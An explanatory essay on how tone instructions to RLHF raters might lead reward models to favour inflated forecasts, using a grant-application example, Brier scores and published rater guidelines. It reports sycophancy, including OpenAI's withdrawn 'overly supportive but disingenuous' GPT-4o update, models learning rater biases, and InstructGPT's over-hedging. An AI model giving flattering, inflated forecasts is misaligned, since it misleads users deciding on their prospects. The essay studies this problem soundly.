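# How tone instructions to raters can teach reward models to favour inflated claims

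## Raters, reward models and calibration

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer shows people, called raters, two answers to the same question, asks which is better, and adjusts the model to write more answers like the preferred one. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT in 2022, and developers of leading chat assistants have relied on versions of it since. Raters work from a guideline, a set of written instructions on what to reward and penalise. Increasingly, a language model called an AI judge does the rater's job, using a similar list of criteria.

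A developer who wants an assistant to sound encouraging, positive or supportive may ask raters to favour answers with that tone. When people ask the assistant about their own prospects, an answer can encourage them either by speaking kindly or by promising more than the evidence supports. Raters who follow an instruction about kindness may also reward over-promising, and the model may then learn to over-promise.

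### From guideline to model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training into three steps. The developer first takes a model that has only learned to continue text and trains it on sample questions and answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Next, raters compare answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a single score. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy towards answers that score well. A penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from its starting point. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this approach, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

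The raters' guideline comes in at the middle step. Lambert writes that a developer often buys comparisons from an outside vendor, and the two agree on detailed instructions before the work begins. The rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce that mark to a label that records only which answer won. The two answers and their label make up a preference pair. The label doesn't include the rater's reason, and winning doesn't mean an answer is correct, since both may be wrong.

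Developers of production systems usually repeat this sequence, revising the preference data and the reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from preference pairs. Much recent training also replaces raters with automatic checks of correctness, mainly in mathematics and programming. Raters still matter for questions about a user's prospects, because developers can seldom check automatically during training whether a particular person's application will succeed.

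To turn choices into scores, the standard reward model uses the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for contests between pairs. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that fitting adjusts the scores until the predicted win rates match those among raters. The gap between the scores of responses A and B is zero if raters split evenly, and about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) if three in four choose A. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted win rates.

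The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. A reward model approximates the raters' preferences, because nobody observes the true reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling comparisons from many raters produces a single score that depends on how the developer sampled and labelled those comparisons. So if three in four raters prefer an overstated answer to an accurate one, a reward model that scores the overstated answer 1.1 higher has fitted their preferences correctly.

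### One question, four answers

An answer's tone is its manner towards the user, such as warm, neutral or cold. Its content is what it asserts, including any probability, whether given as a number or in words like "very likely". Experimenters can vary one while holding the other constant. For example, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared chatbots that had identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and differed only in how they responded to the participants' views.

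The same can be done with a forecast. In an invented example, a user asks an assistant whether a grant application will succeed. The funder accepts 20% of applications, and the assistant has no other information. Here are four possible answers.

| | Calibrated | Inflated |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "Well done for getting this finished, and I hope it goes well. Your chance is about 20%." | "Well done for getting this finished, and I hope it goes well. Your chance is about 70%." |
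| **Plain** | "Your chance is about 20%." | "Your chance is about 70%." |

Any two answers in the same row or column form a matched pair, differing only in content within a row and only in tone within a column. The 70% figure is an inflated claim, meaning one that is more favourable to the user than the evidence supports.

The example includes a published acceptance rate so that it has a right answer, but this also makes the mistake unusually easy to avoid. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 language models a set of questions that stated the odds, including one about a university course that admits 25% of applicants. Every model returned the stated figure. The prompt asked for a number and a sentence or two of reasoning in a fixed format, so the models had no reason to comfort anyone. Still, inflation is more plausible when the model has to work out the odds itself, and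 a rater will also find it harder to spot in those cases.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out to be true. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 20% of the applications it gives a 20% chance will succeed. An assistant that told every applicant to this funder "70%" would be badly calibrated, though no single rejection would prove it.

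The Brier score puts a number on the error. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For the grant application the sums are short:

- The 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the application succeeds and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it fails. Success comes one time in five, so the expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.
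- The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the application succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. The expected score is 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.41.

The 20% forecast has a lower expected score than any other. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best, on average, by giving the true probability. Studies of forecasting by language models, such as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), use it for this reason. Tone does not affect the score, so the warm 20% answer and the plain one both have an expected score of 0.16.

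The Brier score splits into a calibration part and a remainder that *Proper Calibeating* (2026) calls refinement. In the grant example, the remainder is 0.16 for both forecasts, and it reflects uncertainty that nobody can remove without learning more about the application. The overstated forecast scores 0.41, and the additional 0.25 is miscalibration, equal to the square of the 50-point overstatement.

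Calibration is therefore only part of what makes a forecast good. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a forecaster can look well calibrated by repeating the base rate for every question. Giving every applicant the same 20% tells them nothing about their own case, and someone who had read the proposals could do better. With only the acceptance rate to go on, though, 20% is the best figure available, and an assistant has no evidence for a more hopeful one.

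Raters cannot use the Brier score in this way because they compare the answers before any outcome exists. Even if they waited, a single result would not show which forecast was better. One time in five the application succeeds, and then the 70% forecast scores far better than the 20% forecast (0.09 against 0.64). To penalise inflation, a rater has to compare the claim with the evidence behind it, which means knowing the acceptance rate or looking it up.

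### Pleasing a user who has stated no belief

Most research on assistants that please users at the expense of truth calls this behaviour sycophancy. Broadly, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, most often by agreeing with a mistaken belief. The popular definition is narrower and covers only a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) traces this definition to earlier work by Sharma and colleagues.

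The user in the grant example has expressed no belief for the answer "Your chance is about 70%" to agree with, yet it is very likely what the user hoped to hear. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement with a false claim and praise of the user as separate behaviours. The 70% answer contains neither, so a test for agreement or flattery will miss a rosy forecast like this one.

Broader definitions of sycophancy come closer to covering inflated claims. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) use "social sycophancy" to mean affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that the actions made sense. The reply contradicts the user's stated belief but is still welcome. In two experiments with a total of 1,604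 participants, people rated affirming responses about 9% higher in quality than non-affirming ones. This is evidence that pleasing content can earn higher ratings. But the participants were not raters working from a guideline, and the responses concerned the rights and wrongs of personal conflicts, where there is no acceptance rate to check against.

Whether the inflated grant answer counts as sycophancy depends on the definition. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, set three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response a less honest account of the evidence. Poorer calibration can meet the third condition, but a friendly tone alone never counts as sycophancy. By this definition, the warm 20% answer is not sycophantic. The 70% answers fail on honesty, but it is debatable whether a bare question about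 a grant contains a cue. One could argue that anyone who asks is implicitly expressing a wish to succeed, or that the question is neutral and contains no cue.

Specialists have not settled what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with models openly agreeing with a user's checkable error. Only five dealt with subtler sycophancy, in which a model puts the user's comfort first by being warm, reassuring them or avoiding unwelcome feedback. The 106 experts they surveyed reliably classed flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but did not reliably class softened feedback or a deferential tone that way. Findings about sycophancy therefore apply only partly to inflated forecasts, and it is safer to keep the two terms separate.

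A direct measure of optimism in forecasts would be more useful, and Cho and Koshiyama tried to build one. On questions with no stated odds, they asked each model for the probability that something would go well and, separately, for the probability that it would not. Their score is the sum of the two answers minus 100. Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive score, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic, but the score cannot distinguish optimism from pessimism because swapping the two answers leaves it unchanged. They call GPT-5.4-mini optimistic, for example, though it gave good outcomes an average probability of 57% and bad outcomes 56%. An assistant that told the grant applicant "70% success, 30% failure" would score zero, even if 70% were too high, because the two figures add up to 100. The experiment shows that models give inconsistent probabilities when they have to infer the odds,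 but not how far those probabilities lean in the user's favour.

### What an instruction about tone might change

Suppose one group of raters judges the four grant answers under a neutral guideline, and a second group uses the same guideline with a one-sentence instruction added to favour the more encouraging answer. The second group should choose the warm answers over the plain ones more often than the first.

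The comparisons within a row test whether an instruction about tone also changes how raters choose between calibrated and inflated claims. In each comparison, both answers are warm or both are plain, and only the forecast differs. If the instruction affects only the choice between warm and plain, the same share of raters will pick 70% over 20% in both groups. If that share is higher in the second group, the instruction has changed which facts the raters accept, and a reward model trained on their choices will widen the score gap in favour of the inflated claim. The test needs the neutral group because raters might prefer good news even without any guideline.

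Ordinary preference data rarely contains such clean comparisons. Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in several ways, as the warm 70% answer and the plain 20% answer do. A rater who picks the warm 70% answer may have wanted the warmth and put up with the number, liked the number, or never checked it, and the label is the same in each case.

Outsiders can seldom see how raters' labels were produced. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also lists as an open question whether models end up behaving as the instructions to raters specified, which outsiders cannot check because commercial training is secret. Some developers have, however, published their instructions to raters.

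## What rater guidelines say about tone and truth

OpenAI published an unusually detailed set of rater guidelines in 2022, with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. After passing a screening test, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on every pair within a ranking. The guidelines are four years old and don't show what OpenAI tells raters now, but they are still worth reading closely because they explain how a rater should choose when an answer is good in one respect and bad in another.

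### InstructGPT's two orders of priority

For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI asked raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It is clearly written, answers the question the user meant to ask and does not ramble. A truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead. A harmless answer causes no physical, psychological or social harm. OpenAI listed kindness and respect towards other people under harmlessness, along with avoiding bad real-world advice.

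Kindness is the closest thing to a rule about tone in these guidelines. The definition of helpfulness does not mention encouragement or comfort. However, a rater could count disappointment as a psychological harm, and might then judge a truthful but disappointing answer to be harmful.

OpenAI told raters to settle conflicts as follows:

1. In most cases, rank the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one.
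2. Reverse that order only if one answer is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and does not concern a high-stakes subject such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.
3. If two answers are similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user. If that is unclear, mark a tie.
4. In borderline cases, ask which answer you would rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help you.

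Under these rules, the 20% answer to the grant question should beat the 70% answer. An overstatement of 50 points is not slight, and a grant application is similar enough to a loan application for a careful rater to treat it as high-stakes. Raters could still accept milder inflation. Suppose someone asks whether a local magazine will print their short story, and the answer gives them "a good chance" when the evidence supports only "a fair chance". The stakes are low and there is no number to check. If the inflated answer also includes better advice on submitting the story, a rater could apply the exception in good faith.

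The question about the customer assistant also has more than one natural answer. A rater who imagines deciding whether to spend a month on a proposal will want the accurate figure, while one who imagines having already sent it may prefer the encouraging one. OpenAI kept this question for borderline cases, but a rater who does not know the acceptance rate may well see the choice between 20% and 70% as borderline.

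OpenAI's published examples of untruthful answers all involve facts that are plainly true or false, and none contains a probability. In one, the error is a hedge. When asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a model should reject the premise, and replying that the matter is "not totally clear" would be misleading.

Raters followed this order of priority only when they evaluated the finished models. OpenAI had them put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. The reward model therefore learned from choices that raters made under a different priority from the one in the published instructions. OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project, so raters did not label all the training data under the same text. OpenAI was exploring ways to put truth first during training too, mainly by having the model refuse some requests, but saw a risk that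 the model would start refusing harmless ones.

Raters can put helpfulness first without rewarding good news. An accurate forecast helps an applicant decide whether to apply, so a thoughtful rater could choose the 20% answer for its helpfulness alone. InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3, the model it was trained from, by OpenAI's measures. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But OpenAI did not train a second InstructGPT on data that put truth first, so the comparison does not show how the choice of priority affected truthfulness.

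The written rules left much to individual judgement. Raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they had picked randomly between two options.

InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had asked raters to reward epistemic humility (openness about the limits of one's knowledge), and the reward model had picked up the raters' preference for hedges. They did not test this experimentally. If they were right, an instruction about how raters should treat doubt affected the finished model, though it made the model too cautious rather than too hopeful.

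### Open Assistant and Anthropic

LAION, a non-profit that releases open datasets, ran Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build a public alternative to ChatGPT. Volunteers wrote and ranked the assistant's replies, and LAION's *Guidelines* cover the two jobs separately.

Writers were told to be polite and to "talk in a friendly and approachable manner". They were also told to present only information that credible sources had verified, warn the user about anything unverified, and never select facts to push a particular conclusion. The rule about selecting facts would apply to an answer to the grant applicant that mentions every strength of the proposal but leaves out the acceptance rate.

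LAION told volunteers to rank replies by how well they followed the guidelines, with factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost". Friendliness was one of the guidelines, so it could affect a ranking, but it came after those two. LAION did not say which to put first if accuracy and helpfulness conflicted. It told volunteers to penalise replies that lacked adequate warnings or caveats, and to rank a reply that admits ignorance below a correct one and above an incorrect one.

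This three-step order works well for a question like the height of a mountain, but it is harder to apply to a forecast. "About 20%" is the best available answer to the grant question, yet a volunteer cannot look it up and mark it correct as they could a date or a height. "I can't know whether you'll succeed" is true but tells the applicant less. A volunteer might still place it above both forecasts because it is the only reply that no outcome can contradict.

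LAION also told volunteers who scored single replies, rather than ranking them, to research the facts and skip any reply whose accuracy they could not determine. Many forecasts about a person's prospects would fall under that rule. Skipping them keeps bad labels out of the data, but it also leaves a model trained on the scores with little data on these questions.

When scoring single replies, volunteers rated politeness, on a scale from rude to polite, separately from overall quality. They could therefore mark the warm 70% answer as both very polite and poor, which a ranking alone would not allow.

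In its 2022 work on training an assistant with human feedback, Anthropic instead mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. It gave them no wording about tone that could sway their choices and no rule to put accuracy before a pleasing answer, so any preference for good news was their own. This approach is closer to the neutral guideline in the grant example than to one that calls for encouragement.

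### Preachy answers and necessary caveats

Developers have also tried to stop models from lecturing. In May 2024 OpenAI released the first draft of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave. The draft limits refusals to a sentence and requires that they "never be preachy". Disclaimers on legal, medical and financial questions should be concise but must still make clear what the assistant cannot provide.

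Business Insider reported in 2025 on internal training documents with similar rules for raters. The documents had raters score answers for preachiness and flagged the phrase "It is important to remember" as a sign of it.

The aim is reasonable, since a user who asks for a recipe does not need a paragraph on moderation. The difficulty is that writers use the same phrase to introduce facts that a user does need. Take this sentence, in a reply to the grant applicant:

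"It is important to remember that this funder rejects four applications in five."

If a reply has a preachy opening followed by "This funder rejects four applications in five," the opening is tone and the rest is content. A rater who carefully follows the rule against preachiness would prefer a reply that drops the opening and keeps the fact. A hurried rater may prefer a reply that drops both, because it is more pleasant. Both raters have penalised preachiness, but if enough raters choose as the hurried one did, the reward model will give lower scores to answers that include unwelcome base rates.

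A developer could check for this with two matched pairs of replies. In the first pair, both replies give the rejection rate, but only one uses the flagged phrase. In the second, neither uses the phrase, and only one gives the rate. A rule that affects only tone should change raters' choices in the first pair but not the second. The reports on these documents show what raters had to look for but contain no evidence about how they treated such caveats.

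LAION's rule, by contrast, penalises a reply for omitting a necessary caveat. A guideline could contain both rules without contradiction if it specified which caveats are necessary. For a forecast, a workable test would be whether omitting the caveat would change the user's estimate of their chances.

### From instructions for raters to instructions for models

OpenAI intended the 2024 Model Spec partly as a guideline for the people who label its training data. It had not yet used the draft in that form, but it had based parts of the text on documentation already in use for RLHF. Raters had therefore probably seen an earlier version of some of the wording.

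OpenAI asked for evidence-based answers that focus on accuracy and reliability. It also asked for a kind tone and neutral language, especially on controversial subjects. The assistant was supposed to inform people and make them feel heard, without trying to change their minds. In that passage, making people feel heard is a matter of tone, and a model can do it without changing a forecast.

The 2024 draft of the Model Spec also listed "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Under that heading, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

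This is the same order that the Brier score produces. Suppose that the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, and treat "no answer" as a forecast of 50%:

| Outcome in OpenAI's order | Stated chance of "yes" | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 100% | 0 |
| Hedged right answer | 70% | 0.09 |
| No answer | 50% | 0.25 |
| Hedged wrong answer | 30% | 0.49 |
| Confident wrong answer | 0% | 1 |

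OpenAI ranked the types of answer but did not specify how far apart their scores should be. If a confident wrong answer is penalised only slightly more than a hedged wrong one, a model can score best by always sounding sure. A rater who does not yet know the outcome cannot use either this ranking or the Brier score.

OpenAI changed the intended reader of its Model Spec in 2025, and the October version (OpenAI, 2025) consists of instructions addressed directly to the model, apart from an overview and some commentary. The overview lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. An earlier 2025 version asked for both warmth and limited praise. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes OpenAI as also wanting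 the model to act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that the factual part of an answer should not vary with how a user phrases the question. So if a model estimates a 20% chance, it should give that figure in reply to both "What are my chances?" and "Please tell me I have a chance", though it might also offer the second user some sympathy.

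OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance, and the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. Users may ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear.

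Whether these changes encourage inflated claims depends on what counts as style. An applicant may prefer short replies and a friendly manner, and a model that adapts to those preferences does no harm. The applicant may also prefer an estimate of 70% to a lower, honest one. The rule about honest uncertainty forbids the model from adapting to that preference, and OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that a model which optimises for immediate approval fails to use its abilities where people most need them.

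In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had removed passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity along with the style guidance. He considers this a mistake because he does not regard love of humanity as a matter of style. He also objects that many of the new worked examples teach little about hard cases, because several principles already settle their answers. Giving an anxious user a disappointing forecast would be a harder case, since care and honesty both apply and a clumsy model could sacrifice one for the other.

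Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action, as Mowshowitz notes. Under its strict standard of honesty, Claude should not tell even white lies, should avoid flattery, and should convey exactly as much confidence as it has. Claude may choose what to emphasise and may frame bad news with compassion, if the result does not mislead. This standard allows the warm 20% answer but rules out the warm 70% answer, even when the motive is kind.

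Both companies have published principles that allow warmth but rule out inflated claims, but these principles are weak evidence about their training data. A company can use AI judges, people, or both to train a model on such principles, and a rater may work from a much shorter document with different priorities, as InstructGPT's raters did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

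### What is known about current instructions

Evidence on present-day rating comes mostly from leaks and from raters who have spoken to journalists. *Heeaal leuk mensen Haha* (2025), a rater's undercover report in De Groene Amsterdammer, describes work on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI built for freelance trainers. It says the training is meant to make models more useful, friendlier and more "human", and to avoid incorrect, harmful and inappropriate answers. A guideline with both aims needs a rule for cases where the friendlier answer is less correct, but the article's description of the aims does not include one.

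A rater who spoke to Nieman Lab described a narrower use of tone. She reviews real, anonymised chats on Outlier in blocks of about 30 minutes and scores the answers with a rubric, a list of criteria. For a cover letter, she checks that it draws on the experience in the job description, makes grammatical sense and has a suitable tone. Judging tone by whether it suits the task gives a rater no reason to prefer a rosy forecast, although one person's account cannot represent the whole platform.

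Leaked files confirm that developers write detailed instructions on style as well as on facts. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the exposed material included at least seven Google manuals on problems with its Bard chatbot and Meta documents on "expressiveness standards" for speech. An xAI project used 700 prompts to improve the quality of conversation. Meta's standards for expressive speech may have nothing to do with whether an answer is hopeful. Futurism describes guidelines from Surge AI, another labelling company, that were last updated in July 2024 and cover safety subjects such as medical advice and hate speech.

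None of these sources quotes a guideline that tells raters to prefer an answer because it is encouraging, positive or supportive. The closest match is OpenAI's statement that it designs ChatGPT's default personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful". OpenAI said this after withdrawing a flattering update to its GPT-4o model in 2025, and added that such qualities can have unintended side effects. The withdrawn model had given answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", in OpenAI's words as reported by The Verge. OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, not an instruction to raters, so the episode does not show that rater guidelines caused the insincere answers.

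The public documents do not establish that any company instructs raters to favour encouraging responses, or how common such an instruction is. Some private guidelines may well include one, since developers often name warmth and support as aims. Claims about its effects on commercial models therefore hold only if the instruction exists.

The published rules also don't explain how to grade a stated probability. LAION and OpenAI both ranked answers by whether they were right and whether they admitted doubt, so raters must decide for themselves whether to treat "about 70%" as a mistake, a hedge or an attempt to be kind.

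## How a request for encouragement can change what raters accept

Suppose a developer tells raters to prefer the more encouraging of two otherwise similar answers. The instruction does not mention probabilities, but it could lead raters to accept the 70% answer to the grant question in at least three ways. Raters may think it asks for encouraging news as well as an encouraging tone. They may like an answer's pleasant tone and then judge its facts more leniently, which would be a halo effect (a good impression of one quality raising the ratings of unrelated ones). Or they may find a caveat discouraging and mark the answer down for including it.

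These three routes produce the same label, but the rater's beliefs differ. A rater who reads the rule as a request for good news may know that 70% is too high. A rater influenced by the halo effect thinks the figure is about right, and one who dislikes caveats may not have considered it. The evidence for each route comes from similar cases, in which researchers changed a different instruction, varied a different quality of the answer, or gave people no instruction.

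### Two readings of "encouraging"

A coach can encourage a runner by cheering, or by telling her that she is close to the leaders. Cheering is always honest, but the report on her position is honest only if it is true. A rater who has to pick the more encouraging of two answers faces the same ambiguity, and the choice of reading matters a good deal. Here is what the added sentence alone would favour in four pairs of answers to the grant question:

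| Pair | If "encouraging" means the manner | If "encouraging" means the message |
|---|---|---|
| Warm 20% or warm 70% | No preference | Warm 70% |
| Plain 20% or plain 70% | No preference | Plain 70% |
| Warm 20% or plain 70% | Warm 20% | Plain 70% |
| Plain 20% or warm 70% | Warm 70% | Warm 70% |

Encouragement conflicts with accuracy only in the last pair under the first reading, but in all four pairs under the second. The last pair is also the only one that gets the same label under both readings, so a developer who collected only pairs like it could not tell which reading the raters had used.

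A minority of raters could change the result. Suppose 30% of raters choose the warm 70% answer over the warm 20% one under a neutral guideline. The developer then adds its sentence. A third of the raters take it as a request for good news and always choose the 70% answer, while the others choose as before. The share choosing 70% rises to 53% (a third of the raters, plus 30% of the remaining two thirds). In the Bradley-Terry model, the inflated answer goes from 0.85 points behind to 0.13 points ahead, although most raters understood the instruction as the developer meant it.

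Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this kind of latitude "discretion" and compare it with a judge's. They sort preference pairs into three groups. In some pairs, every relevant principle favours the same answer or is neutral, so the rater has nothing to decide. In others, no principle favours either answer. In the rest, at least two principles favour different answers, and the rater decides which one takes priority.

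Their opening illustration resembles the grant example. A user reports feeling tired and having trouble concentrating, and the rater is asked to favour replies that are accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. One possible reply tells the user they are definitely healthy and only need to relax and sleep. A rater who ranks reducing anxiety first could choose it in good faith and so reward a diagnosis that nobody had made. The illustration is a cartoon and contains no data, but it shows how a principle about the user's feelings can lead raters to choose a false statement even if none of them prefers falsehood.

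To measure how often principles conflict, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier project on public input into AI rules. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge pairs of answers from two public datasets about harmful requests, deciding which answer in each pair fitted each principle better. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Even when the principles agreed, human raters had chosen the other answer in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in one from Peking University.

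Nobody had given the raters this list of 21 principles, so those last two figures don't measure disobedience, and GPT-4o's reading of a principle may be wrong. The figures still show how far labels can depart from principles that a developer might assume they reflect. None of the results concerns a rule about encouragement.

One of the paper's measures would suit such a rule well. "Principle supremacy" is the share of conflicts between two principles in which the rater sides with the first:

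supremacy of accuracy over encouragement = (conflicts in which the rater picks the more accurate answer) / (all conflicts between accuracy and encouragement in which the rater has a preference)

A developer could calculate it for raters with and without the added sentence. But someone must first decide which answer is more encouraging, and the table shows that this decision determines whether one pair or all four count as conflicts.

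Repeating questions to check that raters are consistent would not expose the problem either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each can apply their own meaning consistently. By the same reasoning, a rater who always treats "encouraging" as a request for good news would pass the consistency check. To detect this, the developer would have to ask raters how they understood the word, or compare their choices on pairs like the third one in the table.

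### Changing only the question

Even if raters read a word in different ways, a single sentence in their instructions may not have much effect on their choices. The cleanest test of this is a driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), in which people compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Everyone first learned these rules by driving the vehicle themselves.

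The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three questions, with nine people answering each:

- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral version.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to make people add up the points scored on the stretch of route they could see.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to make them consider how far the driving fell short of the best possible play.

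The last two standards can conflict. A vehicle that detours for a coin may score well on the visible stretch but make a poor decision overall. For each standard, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote a formula that predicts which route a person should choose, then checked whether people's choices fit the formula better with the reworded question than with the neutral question.

The question about immediate outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was not statistically significant. In both cases, a reward function learned from the reworded group's choices produced near-optimal driving more often than one learned from the neutral group's. However, the researchers judged this by comparing performance curves and did not test it statistically.

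A follow-up with ten people per question added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random location. This time neither reworded question significantly affected choices in the way the researchers intended. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was supposed to make people weigh the points scored together with where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly shifted their choices towards the decision-making standard.

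All the players knew the scoring rules, whichever question they answered, so the wording changed how they used what they knew. An instruction about encouragement would have to do the same to a rater who has looked up the funder's acceptance rate. The side effect in the follow-up is the closest parallel to a tone rule that changes judgements of fact, because the question moved people towards a standard the researchers had not intended. But with ten people per group and several comparisons, one result at that level of significance could be chance.

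Wording might matter more in a rater's job than in the game, because an answer in prose leaves more room for interpretation than a route on a grid, which has an exact score. But the effect could also be weaker, because the reworded questions openly asked for a different standard. A developer who asks for encouragement has not asked raters to change their standard for facts, and many would not.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey in which fifteen participants rated how harmful it would be to answer certain text requests, on a scale from 1 to 100. The survey included two pairs of requests, and the requests in each pair meant the same thing in different words. Average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points, and the difference was significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not the other. Only two participants (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more, which is hard to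 reconcile with such a large average difference. The survey is too small to settle the size of the effect, and it tested changes to the wording of the requests, not the instructions for rating them.

Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in the PluriHarms dataset that they considered equivalent, rated by up to 100 people. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. For a pair about sabotaging a nuclear reactor, one version averaged 79.6 and the other 64.7, so the wording seems to have moved people in the same direction. For a pair about finding flaws in software, each person's two ratings differed about as often, but the averages were only 1.1 points apart. Individual differences that cancel out add noise to a reward model's training data. A tone rule would produce inflated claims only if it moved raters in the same direction, as the reactor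 wording seems to have done.

### How a good impression can spread to the facts

A rater can misread a rule without making any factual mistake, but a halo effect involves one. The best evidence that an answer's manner can cause such mistakes concerns confidence, not warmth. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden prompts that set the style of their answers. One prompt asked for authoritative, persuasive answers, as if from an expert, another asked for cautious and uncertain ones, and two more varied the complexity of the language. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions.

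Crowdworkers saw the answers but not the hidden prompts. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the language was. The researchers collected 7,200 sets of ratings on 1,500 answers. Because a prompt about style might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the three authors checked 300 answers themselves as a stand-in for expert judgement. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding those in which the model refused to help.

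| Hidden prompt | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers found fewer errors than Hosking and colleagues did in every style, especially in assertive answers. They found errors at about a fifth of the authors' rate in ordinary answers, a tenth in assertive ones, and more than half in cautious ones. As a result, crowdworkers found the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the authors found the reverse. The authors noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

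Assertive answers also scored better overall. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This correlation does not show which caused which. People may reward assertive writing, or they may call an answer assertive because they already think it is good.

The comparison with the authors' checks is more informative, but the authors knew what they were testing and described their own ratings as not strictly unbiased. The hidden prompts also changed what the answers asserted as well as how they sounded, so the answers were not matched pairs. Some of the gap could come from an assertive model making errors that are harder to spot.

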